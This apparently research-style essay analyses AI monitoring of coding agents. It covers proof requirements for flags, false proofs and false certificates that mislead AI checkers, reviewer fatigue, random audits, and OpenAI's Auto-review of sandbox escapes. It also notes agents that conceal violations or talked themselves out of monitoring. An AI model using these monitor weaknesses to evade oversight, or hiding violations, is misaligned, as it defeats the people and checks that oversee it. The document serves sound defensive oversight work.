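Two tests can do worse than one because the government must lower the bar on the first test to give the second one anything to decide. This lets in lower-risk people, and the second test is too noisy to remove them all. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that when two tests are equally noisy and have the same passing score, using only one always does better if places are scarce enough. Using both does better when places are plentiful, which in their example means that more than 70% of people can be treated. With enough tests, the selection becomes almost perfect.

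Reviews are scarce, at fifty for 10,000 sessions, but the theorem doesn't apply directly. It covers tests that are repeated rough measurements of the same quantity, whereas a demonstration can come close to settling a yes-or-no question. The second stage in the theorem also ignores the score from the first. The theorem is still a useful warning against assuming that a more accurate second check must improve the outcome.

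### When provability depends on the score

The product *t* × *d* is exact if the company measures *d* on violations that the monitor flagged, since *d* is then the share of those flags that pass. It is an approximation if *d* comes from another source, such as a test on all known violations or on flags above a different threshold. The approximation assumes that violations with high scores are no easier or harder to prove than the rest.

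Medical researchers make the same assumption when they multiply the accuracy of two tests. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, the assumption is common partly because it simplifies the math and partly because test makers don't usually report how their tests depend on one another. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call it a strong assumption. They also note that adding a test can make a sequence of tests worse overall, depending on how accurate the tests are, how they are related and how common the disease is.

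Violations that are easier to flag may be either easier or harder to prove. An agent that copies a whole password file leaves more traces than one that copies a single line, so its violation may be easier both to flag and to prove. But a monitor may become confident only at the end of a session, after the agent has deleted the files needed to demonstrate the violation.

A correction for dependent tests appears in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, which is about diagnosing a disease in sheep. In the terms used here, let *d₀* be the share of all violations, flagged or not, that the monitor could prove. The share that it both flags and proves is

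*td₀* + *c*,

where *c* is the covariance between flagging and proving among violations. It is positive if the violations that the monitor flags are easier to prove than the ones it misses.

When the monitor flags nearly all violations, this correction is small. With *t* = 0.9 and *d₀* = 0.65, assuming independence gives 58.5%, and the true figure is between 55% and 65%. With a strict threshold that flags only half of all violations, assuming independence gives 32.5%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 15% to 50%. A company that plans to combine a strict threshold with a proof requirement therefore can't rely on a demonstration rate measured on violations in general.

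For false flags, the error can be large. Suppose the monitor would produce an acceptable false proof for 5% of harmless sessions. If a session's score is unrelated to whether it yields such a proof, 15 of the 300 daily false flags pass. But if the harmless sessions that look most suspicious also yield convincing false proofs, all 300 could pass. Noumi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about two-stage checking. A scorer and a judge from the same model family tend to be wrong about the same cases, and in the extreme the judge adds nothing.

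Even a careful company could overestimate *d* by measuring it on past incidents, because most confirmed incidents come from flags its reviewers have read, which are the ones with the highest scores. Suppose the monitor can prove 80% of the violations in the top 50 flags but only 20% of those below. The company would measure *d* as 80% and expect the rule to find 7.2 violations a day. The rule would actually find 4.8 (4 of the 5 high-scoring violations and 0.8 of the other 4), which is fewer than the company was finding by reading the top 50.

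The remaining assumptions matter less, and some favour the higher threshold. The calculation assumes reviewers recognise every violation, but they may miss some when they have only a log to read. If they recognised 80% of violations without a demonstration and all of them with one, they would find four a day by reading the top 50, and the rule would catch more whenever *d* exceeded 44%. A flag with a demonstration may also be quicker to review. The company can measure both effects by giving reviewers known violations with and without their demonstrations.

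The exact value of *e* has little effect in this example. It could rise to nearly 15%, about the rate for AnyPoC's Opus version, before the surviving flags exceeded the 50 a day that reviewers can read.

### When the worst violations are hardest to prove

So far every violation has counted the same. Suppose seven of the nine flagged violations each do one unit of harm and the other two each do ten. The seven might be flaws in code, which the monitor can prove 80% of the time. The other two might be data thefts from sessions that are hard to recreate, and the monitor can prove those thefts only 12.5% of the time.

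| Kind of violation | Flagged | *d* | Proved | Harm flagged | Harm proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 7 | 80% | 5.6 | 7 | 5.6 |
| Severe | 2 | 12.5% | 0.25 | 20 | 2.5 |
| All | 9 | 65% | 5.85 | 27 | 8.1 |

The overall demonstration rate is 65%, exactly as before, but the rule keeps only 30% of the harm. To calculate the second figure, the company weights each violation's chance of being proved by the harm it does:

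*d_h* = Σ*h_i d_i* / Σ*h_i*,

where *h_i* is the harm from violation *i* and *d_i* is the chance that the monitor can prove it. Multiplying *d_h* by the share of all harm that the monitor flags gives harm-weighted recall.

This reverses the comparison with a higher threshold, which now catches more harm than the rule. If severity is unrelated to the score, the five violations in the top 50 account for 15 of the 27 units of harm on average. The rule catches more than five violations, but they account for only 8.1 units. To match the threshold, the monitor would have to prove at least 47% of the severe violations. The rule still catches more harm than random review, which catches 4.4 units, but random review would now match it at about 93 reviews a day.

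The true average for the higher threshold could be very different from 15. The threshold would catch 23 units if both severe violations were in the top 50, but only five if neither was, in which case the rule would do better. A company with too few severe incidents to know which case is more likely should calculate both.

Severe cases may be harder to prove. Noumi and colleagues point out that testing tools often record an attack as failed when they couldn't evaluate it. They argue that this disproportionately affects serious cases, because an AI provider is more likely to block or cut short a response when an attack is working, but they don't measure how often this happens. An evidence requirement creates the same risk when it treats a suspicion that couldn't be tested as unfounded.

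### Requiring proof before dropping a flag

Nie and colleagues instead start by limiting the share of correct solutions that a filter may discard, for example to 5%, and then look for the filter that removes the most wrong ones within that limit. Under the same standard, a company would reject any evidence requirement with *d* below 95%, no matter how many reviews it saved.

Their filter also reverses the burden of proof by dropping a solution only after confirming an error in it. One model divides the solution into progressively smaller parts and searches the whole and each part for possible errors. Another decides whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. If it confirms none, the solution goes to a human. For a monitor, the equivalent rule would drop a flag only if a checker could show that the behaviour was harmless. In the billing case, the checker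 might show that the packet contained only a version number.

With the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and a 5% limit on losses, the filter removed 70% of wrong solutions on a set of university competition problems, compared with 38% when the model voted several times on each solution. On research-level problems, the filter removed 58%, compared with 36% for voting. Further training of the second model raised the filter's rates to 90% and 62%.

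If a company could match the trained filter's rates on its own flags, the reversed rule in the running example would catch many more violations than the original rule at the higher rate and about as many at the lower. At 90%, about 40 flags would remain, including 8.55 of the nine true ones, and reviewers could read all 40. At 62%, about 122 would remain, and reviewers who read the highest-scoring flags first would find about 5.8 violations, nearly the same as under the original rule.

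These figures probably overstate what a company would achieve. Nie and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same problems they reported results on, and when the untrained filter had to keep every correct solution, it removed nothing from the competition set. A checker can also search a mathematical solution for an error because the whole argument is there, whereas the innocent explanation for an agent's behaviour may depend on something outside the log, such as a contract with the company that owns the address. Still, if a company can't prove most of its true flags, it should test whether it can disprove most of the false ones.

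### What it costs to attempt the proofs

Both rules require work on every flag, including the false ones. AnyPoC cost an average of $2.61 per report in its Codex version and $5.02 in its Opus version. At those prices, attempting proofs for 309 flags a day would cost $806 to $1,551 daily, or roughly $290,000 to $570,000 a year. The cheaper Codex version also accepted fewer false proofs and had almost the same demonstration rate.

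A monitor's cost per flag could be higher or lower than AnyPoC's. It could be lower because AnyPoC rejected many false reports before attempting a demonstration, and 97% of the flags in the running example are false, compared with half of the reports in the AnyPoC test. It could be higher because reconstructing an agent's session may take more work than triggering a bug in a program that is already installed. Reusing notes from earlier attempts reduced AnyPoC's average cost from $5.02 to $4.67 in a separate run on the true reports.

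The alternative, reading flags in order of score, takes about 105 reviews to find the 5.85 violations that the rule finds with 21, so the company pays between $10 and $18 for each of the 84 reviews it avoids. If a review takes forty minutes, as in the billing case, that is much less than the reviewer's time would cost. Zhao and colleagues report a similar saving in practice, with three researchers reducing about 2,700 candidate reports to 121 new bugs. The 121 doesn't include any real bugs that AnyPoC discarded.

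The cost of proving a violation also varies with the flag's score. At *d* = 0.65, the company would spend $40 to $77 on attempts for each violation it proved among the 50 highest-scoring flags, and $260 to $500 among the other 259. But without proof attempts, reviewers would already find a violation in one of every ten high-scoring flags they read. Among the lower-scoring flags, they would have to read about 65 to find one, which would take some 43 hours. With proof attempts, they would read about six. The company would therefore benefit most from spending the money on flags that nobody would otherwise have time to read.

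## Checking that the proofs are real

Requiring a monitor to prove its suspicions can make false proofs more likely. Training rewards AI models for output that looks successful, so a proof that only looks right may earn the same reward as a real one. A monitor that must attach a proof to every flag may therefore produce one even when nothing is wrong.

### What coding agents offer as proof

Zhao and colleagues found this tendency in both of the ordinary coding agents they tested. The agents could answer that no demonstration was possible, but Codex still offered one for 82 of the 96 false reports (85%), and Claude Code's rate was 96%. Even when the bug was real, 51 of Claude Code's 94 demonstrations and 40 of Codex's 87 failed to show it properly.

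The researchers marked a demonstration invalid if it was a separate program that only imitated the software, or if it relied on an unrealistic setup when normal use could have triggered the bug. They also rejected demonstrations that crashed for an unrelated reason. A monitor could make similar mistakes in the billing case, such as writing its own script that sends the dummy passwords, which would not be evidence about the agent's script.

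The table applies the measured rates to the running example, in which nine of the 309 daily flags are violations.

| System producing the proofs | True flags with a proof | False flags with a proof | Share of proved flags that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 8.8 | 287.5 | 3% |
| Codex | 8.2 | 256.3 | 3% |
| AnyPoC, Opus version | 6.4 | 43.8 | 13% |
| AnyPoC, Codex version | 5.9 | 12.5 | 32% |

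Without any proof, 2.9% of the flags are violations, so a reviewer learns almost nothing from a demonstration by either ordinary agent. Running the agent again doesn't solve the problem. When Zhao and colleagues ran Claude Code twice on every report to match AnyPoC's cost, it left people 366 demonstrations to check. AnyPoC left them 82, with valid demonstrations for more of the true reports.

### Four checks on a proof

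AnyPoC starts by checking the facts in the report. One false report said that Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, broke a rule of the Rust language by copying zero bytes from a null pointer. AnyPoC's analyser confirmed that the code made this copy. It then compared two versions of the Rust documentation, found that the rule had changed and rejected the report. Running the program could not have revealed the error, because the report was wrong only about whether Rust allowed the copy. In the billing case, the monitor should likewise check whether the outside address is on the company's list of approved services before it runs anything.

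The next step is to state what result would confirm the suspicion, because otherwise almost any odd output can pass as confirmation. In one report, the suspicion was that a program cut a 64-bit number to 32 bits, which could make it overflow. AnyPoC's checker predicted that a real overflow would trigger an error from a tool that detects undefined behaviour. It copied the demonstration into a fresh workspace and ran it under several settings, but the error never appeared, so it rejected the proof. The fresh workspace matters because files left over from earlier attempts can produce the expected result by themselves.

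AnyPoC's checker chooses the signal after reading the prover's demonstration and logs, so a misleading log could still influence the choice. A company can avoid this by choosing the signal when the monitor raises the flag. In the billing case, the signal could be a packet sent to the named address that contains the exact dummy password. A crash or a packet with other contents would not count.

The checker also does not see the prover's reasoning. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that the report under review can bias an AI judge. In Agarwal's work on wolfSSL, three agents misread the byte order in the same specification, and a fourth that had not seen their conclusions noticed the mistake. He also cites an experiment by Song (2026) in which reviewers with a fresh context did better than reviewers working in the session that produced the work.

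These precautions don't make the final check reliable. Across its two versions, AnyPoC's checker rejected only 13 of the 31 false reports that reached it (42%). These were probably the hardest cases, because the earlier stages had already removed most of the false reports.

A demonstration can pass all four checks and still measure the wrong thing. The wolfSSL proof that detected its own calculation would probably have done so again on a fresh machine. Agarwal responded with a rule that a demonstration must measure the target's behaviour, not its own by-products. A checker can enforce this by repeating the demonstration with the suspected cause removed. In the billing case, the checker would delete the line the agent added and rerun the build script. If the dummy passwords still left the machine, something else would be sending them, possibly the test itself.

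### More than 80 agents and one test

A vote among AI reviewers is easier to arrange than a rerun because it needs no isolated machine, but it can fail badly. Agarwal writes that all of the more than 80 agents, including the ten reviewers, had endorsed the OpenSSL flaw that a single test ruled out.

The attack would have required OpenSSL to respond differently to altered messages depending on whether their padding was valid. The agents all wrongly assumed that valid padding meant OpenSSL had recovered the real encryption key. That is true of the original message, but an altered message with valid padding produces a wrong key. The wrong key then fails a later integrity check, just as invalid padding would, so the attacker sees the same response either way.

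Adding reviewers helped so little because their errors were not independent. Agarwal cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that when two language models are both wrong, they agree about 60% of the time.

After the OpenSSL failure, he made a practical test part of his method, called Refute-or-Promote. The final version has four stages.

| Stage | What happens | What it is meant to remove |
|---|---|---|
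| A | One agent argues that the flaw is real, and two who see only the claim try to refute it | Claims that the code contradicts, and agreement copied from the first agent's reasoning |
| B | Two agents argue for the flaw and three against, with different amounts of background | Mistakes caused by what the reviewers have been told |
| C | Agents test the flaw in practice and challenge its severity rating | Flaws that exist only on paper, and exaggerated ratings |
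| D | A model from a different family reviews a short summary | Mistakes that related models share |

The agents that argue for a flaw are meant to keep the others from discarding real flaws. Stage C also has an exception that lets a candidate with a strong argument but no test result continue to stage D with a warning attached.

It is unclear how much each stage contributes. Agarwal estimates that stage A removed about 63% of some 171 candidates and stage B about 42% of the rest. Together, those figures account for nearly all of the roughly 135 rejections, yet he also credits stage D with about five. He assigned the rejections to stages afterwards, without a second rater, and never tested the method with a stage left out. Some separate evidence supports using a second model family. On libfuse, a library for building file systems, a model from another family found mistakes in three of 19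 fixes that the first family's agents had approved.

### How a false certificate affects a monitor

Being told the supposed answer can also mislead a checker. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested this with 237 AI-written solutions to 79 hard physics questions. They recorded whether each final answer was right and which step contained the first mistake. AI monitors then read the solutions and flagged any that seemed to contain a mistake. Some monitors also received a certificate, a final answer that the instructions described as known to be correct.

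For 82 solutions with a wrong final answer, the researchers compared a true certificate with a false one that repeated the solution's wrong answer. Averaged over seven monitors, the share of solutions flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower with the false certificate than with the true one, and 38.9 points lower than with no certificate.

The false certificate also misled stronger monitors. It cut the share of solutions that Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged from 84% with no certificate to 27%, and the share that Claude Fable 5 flagged from 83% to 19%. In 177 cases, a monitor without a certificate had identified the exact step with the first mistake. When given the false certificate, the monitors passed the solution as correct in 98 of those cases.

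The reverse experiment is more relevant to false proofs. The researchers took 50 solutions with no mistakes and supplied a false certificate that contradicted the final answer. Flagging rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the new flags the monitor blamed a particular step in the working. A monitor with a false belief can thus invent a specific reason for it, which might satisfy a rule that requires only a stated reason.

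The monitors reasonably gave the certificate some weight, since they were told in the instructions that it was correct. But reference answers are sometimes wrong. Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had a defective official answer. The experiment involved ordinary physics mistakes, so the effects could be larger or smaller for monitors that look for misconduct.

Asking the checker to form its own view first helps only partly. In another test, monitors judged each solution, then saw the true answer and could revise their verdict. They caught 94% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed. However, 24 solutions had reached the right answer despite a mistake in the reasoning. On these, monitors withdrew correct flags about 19 percentage points more often after seeing the answer than after being asked to reconsider without it. A monitor of AI agents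 could make the same error by treating an agent's completion of its task as evidence that the agent had done nothing wrong along the way.

### False assurances and false alarms

How carefully a model checks evidence may depend on whether the evidence is reassuring. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models to judge pairs of C and C++ functions, one with a real vulnerability and one repaired. Each function came with notes like those a code-analysis program produces. Some notes on the vulnerable functions were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and some on the repaired functions were false alarms that an existing check was missing. The researchers compared both kinds with true notes about the same operations.

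The table shows how false notes changed each model's accuracy, in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes that were statistically significant.

| Model | Vulnerable functions identified, with false assurances | Repaired functions cleared, with false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | −11* | +12* |
| DeepSeek-flash, with reasoning | +4 | +18* |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro, with reasoning | −14 | +4 |
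| Qwen-plus | −1 | +7 |
| GLM-5.2 | −19* | No significant fall |
| Kimi K3 | −19* | No significant fall |
| Qwen3.7-flash | −14* | No significant fall |
| Qwen3.7-max | −13* | No significant fall |
| Qwen3.7-plus, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash and Kimi K2.6 | No significant fall | No significant fall |

False assurances made several models miss real vulnerabilities, but false alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy. DeepSeek-chat disputed the false alarm in 80% of its answers and the false assurance in only 28%. Liu and Gao suggest that a note about a missing check prompts a model to look for it, while a note that the check is present gives the model a reason to stop looking. The notes could have little effect on some models, since these called nearly every function vulnerable regardless.

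These results seem to conflict with the physics experiment, where false certificates easily produced false flags. The results probably differ because the models could find the supposedly missing check in the code they were given, whereas a hard physics answer takes a lot of work to verify. The physics monitors had also been told that the answer was correct. A company should therefore prefer proofs that the checker can compare directly with the log or the code.

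The reversed rule drops a flag only after a checker shows that the behaviour was harmless. It therefore depends on assurances that nothing is wrong, which need more careful checking than demonstrations of a violation. In the billing case, the assurance might be that the outside address belongs to the company's error-tracking service. If the checker accepts this without looking it up and it is false, no human will see the flag.

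Relabelling the assurances as claims still to be verified did not reliably help. It raised DeepSeek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the functions used to choose the wording, but by a statistically insignificant 8 points on new ones. Checking each claim in a separate call, then listing the refuted claims for the model, worked better. On new functions, it raised the share of vulnerabilities identified from 54% to 66% for DeepSeek-chat and from 78% to 84% for Qwen-plus, though the Qwen-plus gain could be due to chance.

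### Whether people notice false demonstrations

Some false proofs will still reach human reviewers, and there is little evidence on how many they detect. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) describes bug-bounty reports with fabricated evidence that look convincing at first and take hours to disprove. It predicts that reviewers will rely more on rerunning demonstrations as bad reports become harder to recognise from their wording. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) cites Kabir and colleagues (2024), who found that readers preferred clear, well-structured AI explanations even when these were wrong. That is a reason to worry about persuasive reports, but the study didn't measure how people judge a demonstration they can run.

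Demonstrations seem to influence reviewers considerably. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, built a system that writes demonstrations for AI-generated reviews of proposed changes to Linux. It produced one for 49 of 100 recent reviews. Maintainers confirmed 69.4% of the reports with these demonstrations, compared with 9.3% of those with only text.

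This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of adding a demonstration to a given report. The system could demonstrate only some of the suspected bugs, and those were more likely to be real in the first place. The 9.3% is also low partly because only about a fifth of the text-only reviews received any reply. The figures also don't measure how often maintainers would accept a false demonstration. On one set of known bugs, about one in ten of the system's demonstrations was invalid, so false ones can occur.

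Suppose the rule in the running example lets through 5.85 true flags and 15 false ones a day, all with accepted proofs. If reviewers believed one in five of the proofs behind the false flags, they would confirm three innocent sessions a day as violations. About a third of all confirmed violations would be mistakes, and the company might restrict agents that had done nothing wrong.

A company can measure how often reviewers accept false demonstrations by adding known false ones to their queue without labeling them. If reviewers reject all of 50 such demonstrations, their true rate of accepting false ones is probably below about 6%. The test should include demonstrations that run correctly but measure the wrong thing, because a reviewer who only reruns them would miss the problem.

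### When stricter checks discard real proofs

Each added check may lower *e*, but it may also reject valid proofs and so lower *d*. The Codex version of AnyPoC rejected more of both the true and the false reports than the Opus version. This was still a good tradeoff, because it accepted ten fewer false proofs and produced only one fewer valid demonstration. But the two versions run on different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stricter checking.

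Liu and Gao's separate check shows a less favourable tradeoff between removing false alarms and keeping true warnings. When they asked DeepSeek-chat to verify individual notes, it refuted 79% of the false alarms but also 45% of the true warnings. It confirmed only 31% of the true warnings and called the remaining 24% unclear. A company using such a check would have to decide whether to escalate unclear cases.

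| Extra check in the running example | True flags left | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 15 | 28% |
| Reject only what it refutes | 3.2 | 3.2 | 51% |
| Accept only what it confirms | 1.8 | 0.9 | 67% |

The extra check makes the queue look much better, but reviewers would find fewer violations because they could already read all 21 flags. They would find about 2.6 fewer a day under the milder version and four fewer under the stricter one. The milder version would help only if they had time to read 11 or fewer flags. These figures come from one model's judgements of short notes about code, and a checker that can rerun a demonstration might do better.

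A check like AnyPoC's on whether a demonstration is realistic needs particular care, because it could remove real bugs along with contrived tests. For example, it might have removed the overflow in lcms2 while the smallest known trigger was still 174 megabytes.

Before adding a check, a company can test it on demonstrations that people have already confirmed. If the check rejects ten of 100, *d* would fall from 65% to 58.5%, and in the running example the rule would find about 5.3 violations a day instead of 5.85. That is still more than the five that reviewers find by reading the 50 highest scores, but a second check with the same loss would lower it to about 4.7.

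## Handling flags that come without proof

In the running example, the monitor attaches an accepted proof to about 21 of its 309 daily flags. About three of the other 288 are violations. A strict evidence requirement discards all 288, but a company has other options.

| Treatment | When it is the right choice |
|---|---|
| Discard the flag | The monitor found good evidence that the behaviour was harmless, or a review would cost more than it is worth |
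| Review it after the proved flags | Reviewers have time left, and the scores help them pick out likely violations |
| Review a random sample | The company needs to know how many true flags the rule is blocking |
| Take a cheap, reversible step | The harm could happen before anyone reads the flag, and a delay does little damage |

A company can combine these, for example by holding a risky action while the flag waits in the queue.

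Discarding unproved flags is hardest to justify when a violation could be serious. About 1.1% of these flags are violations. With the costs used earlier for a check and a false alarm, reading a flag is worthwhile if catching a violation prevents harm that outweighs about 450 checks. Stolen passwords might do that much harm, though many code flaws would not.

A flag's priority should also depend on why the proof is missing. The flag should keep its original priority if the monitor couldn't run a test, but it can move down the queue if the monitor ran several good tests and found nothing.

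### Ordering the queue by proof

A company can have reviewers read proved flags first and spend any remaining time on unproved ones. For the same audit budget, this finds at least as many violations as admitting only proved flags, provided that the extra reading doesn't make reviewers less careful. If the proved flags use up the whole budget, the two rules give the same result. Otherwise, the extra reviews may find more violations without taking time from the proved flags.

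In the running example, reviewers use 21 reviews on proved flags and find 5.85 violations a day. If they use the other 29 on a random sample of the 288 unproved flags, they find another 0.32 (29 × 3.15/288), for a total of about 6.2.

Choosing those 29 flags by score finds more violations. If violations with high scores are no easier to prove than the rest, about 44 of the 50 highest-scoring flags lack a proof, and 1.75 of those 44 are violations. Reading 29 of the 44 finds about 1.1 violations, which brings the total to 7.0.

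The last column of the table uses the earlier example in which two of the nine flagged violations do ten times as much harm as the others and are rarely provable.

| What the reviewers read | Violations found per day | Units of harm found per day |
|---|---|---|
| Proved flags only | 5.85 | 8.1 |
| Proved flags, then 29 unproved at random | 6.2 | 10.0 |
| Proved flags, then the 29 unproved with the highest scores | 7.0 | 14.9 |
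| The 50 highest scores, ignoring proof | 5 | 15 |

Ordering by proof and then by score catches about as much harm as the higher threshold, while finding two more violations a day.

Using proof to order flags, rather than to decide which ones to admit, also makes a low demonstration rate (*d*) less damaging. Ordering flags by proof and then by score finds more violations than reading the 50 highest-scoring flags once *d* is above about 27%. Admitting only flags with proof does so once *d* is above about 56%. At the more cautious estimate of *d* = 50%, ordering finds about 6.2 violations a day and admission finds 4.5.

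Reviewers should check proved flags first only if those flags are more likely to be violations than the unproved flags they displace. In the running example, the chance of a violation is 28% for a proved flag and 4% for an unproved one with a top-50 score. If the monitor attached a demonstration to almost every false flag, as the ordinary coding agents did in the AnyPoC test, reviewers would do better to ignore the proofs and rank flags by score. When the harm varies a lot, the company should rank flags by the probability of a violation multiplied by the harm it could cause.

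### What reviewers miss when most flags are false

The main objection to ordering is that reviewers who see many false alarms stop looking carefully. In the running example, more than a quarter of the proved flags are violations, compared with about one in 90 unproved flags.

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets in a visual search when targets appear in 10% of trials or fewer. The paper cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. In a study of 60 people who searched for either rare or common targets, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

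Evidence about people who supervise AI agents supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, and suggests that approval can become a habit. Most requests are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in a test with dangerous commands, described by Hyrax, human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 (14%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

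If reviewers missed 40% of the violations among the unproved flags, the 29 random reviews would find 0.19 violations a day instead of 0.32. The daily total would still be about 6.0, slightly more than under admission by proof. Carelessness with unproved flags can therefore reduce the gain, but it cannot by itself bring the total below the level under admission by proof.

The greater danger is that reviewers become careless with the proved flags too. The gain from random review would disappear if the extra reading made them miss 5% of all the violations they see, and the gain from reviewing by score would disappear at about 16%. The drop in the command test was much larger than either figure. But approving a command may take seconds, while a review in the billing case takes forty minutes and a proved flag comes with something to rerun. None of these experiments measured fatigue in investigations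 of that kind. Catching an extra 0.3 violations a day isn't enough by itself to justify random review, but the gain from reviewing by score leaves a reasonable margin for missed violations.

A company can reduce the risk by having reviewers read the proved flags at the start of the day, or by giving the unproved ones to different people. It can also plant known violations in the queue. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that participants missed fewer rare targets when the researchers mixed in known targets and told them afterwards whether they had been right. The benefit was largest for the kinds of target planted most often, so a company should plant every kind of violation it cares about. One planted case a day would take up one of the 29 reviews and roughly quadruple how often reviewers see a violation among the unproved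 flags.

Other remedies look less promising. *Individual differences* describes earlier experiments in which neither slowing people down nor having two people search together helped them find more rare targets. Bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but also led to more false alarms.

### What a random sample reveals

Random review is more valuable as a measurement. Over 30 days, reviewers who read 29 flags a day cover 870 of about 8,640 unproved flags and should find about 10 violations. If they find 10, the 95% interval is roughly 5 to 18. Because they read about one flag in ten, the company can estimate that the rule would have blocked about 100 true flags that month, with a plausible range of 50 to 180.

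Over the same month, reviewers confirm about 175 violations among the proved flags. The estimated demonstration rate is therefore 175/275, or 64%, with a plausible range of about 49% to 78%. This estimate is a useful check on the rate measured before launch because it comes from real cases, including kinds nobody thought to plant.

One month is too short to detect a moderate decline in *d*. If *d* fell from 65% to 50%, the expected number of violations in the monthly sample would rise only from 9.5 to 13.5. Over three months, it would rise from about 28 to 41, which would probably be distinguishable from chance variation.

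Smaller review teams learn much more slowly. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026) reports that people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week from its monitoring of internal coding agents. A team that reviewed thirty random flags a week from the unproved queue in the running example would find a violation only about once every three weeks.

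A company can sample some flags more heavily than others if it records each flag's chance of selection, much as Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes uses of agents more heavily. For example, it could choose 20 flags a day at random from the 44 unproved ones with top-50 scores and nine from the other 244. Each violation found in the high-scoring group would represent about two, and each one in the low-scoring group about 27. This design finds 0.84 violations a day instead of 0.32, and its monthly estimate is only slightly less precise. However, much of that estimate depends on the one or two violations that reviewers find in the low-scoring group.

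Sampling unproved flags can't reveal violations that the monitor never flagged. The running example has one such violation a day, but the sample would look the same if there were 100. The company needs to plant violations or randomly check unflagged sessions to learn about them.

Reviewers must also recognise the violations in the sample, which may be hard when the monitor couldn't prove them. If they missed four of the 10, the company would estimate *d* at about 74% instead of 64%, making the rule look better than it is. Planted cases help correct this. If reviewers catch 60% of them, the company can divide the number of real violations found by 0.6, assuming the planted cases are about as hard to recognise as the real ones.

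### Holding an action without proof

Some harm can happen before a review is finished. In the billing case, the company could block the packet to the unfamiliar address while the agent continues the repair. If the address turns out to belong to the error-tracking service, the company can release the packet an hour later, and the delay will have done little harm. The company can also save a copy of the machine before anything changes, which may let the monitor produce a demonstration afterwards.

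A temporary measure can rest on suspicion alone. OpenAI tells developers that its misalignment monitoring can stop a conversation over a potential issue, but that a flag means only that the agent's actions need review. A lasting measure, such as withdrawing the agent, should require confirmation.

Holding all 288 unproved flags would delay about 90 harmless sessions for each violation it stopped. This is worthwhile if stopping one violation matters more than avoiding 90 such delays. That could easily be true for a short pause before sending data to an unknown address, but it might not be for holding an urgent payment.

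The monitor has to judge the action before it happens. Help Net Security reports that the monitors for internal coding agents at Anthropic and OpenAI read sessions only after they end, so a warning can arrive after the company has merged the agent's code.

Someone also has to decide when a hold ends. If every held action waits for a human, the company has the same queue as before, and its agents are stalled too. If holds expire automatically, violations go ahead without review. A second AI agent could also make the decision.

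### Auto-review

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses such an agent with Codex, its coding agent. Codex normally runs in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. Previously, it had to ask the user before doing anything outside it. Many users avoided these interruptions by switching the restrictions off or writing very broad exceptions, such as allowing every command that begins with "python".

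With Auto-review, a separate agent approves or denies each request to act outside the sandbox after considering what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the likely effects. It is meant to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm, such as leaking secrets or deleting data, but it may allow a risky action that the user explicitly requested. The version released in April 2026 ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting.

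When Auto-review denies a request, it gives a reason, so Codex can look for a safer way to do the task. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found another way to continue after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without Auto-review, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. If Auto-review denies Codex repeatedly, the system stops the session.

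| Cases tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic cases of an overeager agent, such as one about to delete data or weaken security | 90.3% denied |
| Synthetic attacks with planted instructions to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data | 99.3% denied |
| Sessions from the hard part of MonitoringBench, a test set for monitors | At least one action denied in 96.1% |

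Auto-review would have denied 0.9% of the requests that users approved, which is a rough estimate of its false-positive rate. Some of those denials may have been correct, since users approve many requests out of habit. The synthetic cases give an idea of its recall but may be easier or harder than real ones. When the planted instructions also included deleting or tampering with data, the share it denied fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the cases it allowed were not serious enough to deny.

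Suppose one of the 720 requests is dangerous. Auto-review would probably deny it, along with six or seven harmless ones, so about one denial in eight would be correct. That precision would be a problem if a human had to spend forty minutes checking each denial. But a mistaken denial here usually does little harm, because Codex continues another way more than half the time. Requiring a demonstration before each denial would make little sense, since often the surest way to demonstrate that an action is harmful is to let it happen.

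Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues don't present it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Testers also misled it into approving some commands. It therefore complements a monitor that reads whole sessions but can't replace one. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), by October 2026 OpenAI required auto-review for all internal use of Codex and had given it specific instructions to keep misalignment monitoring in place.

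### When random audits deter violations

Random reviews might also discourage violations if the agent considers the chance of an audit. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models an agent that chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and decides how much effort to spend hiding the unauthorised one. The provider that trains the agent chooses how often to audit it and how large a penalty to put in its training objective.

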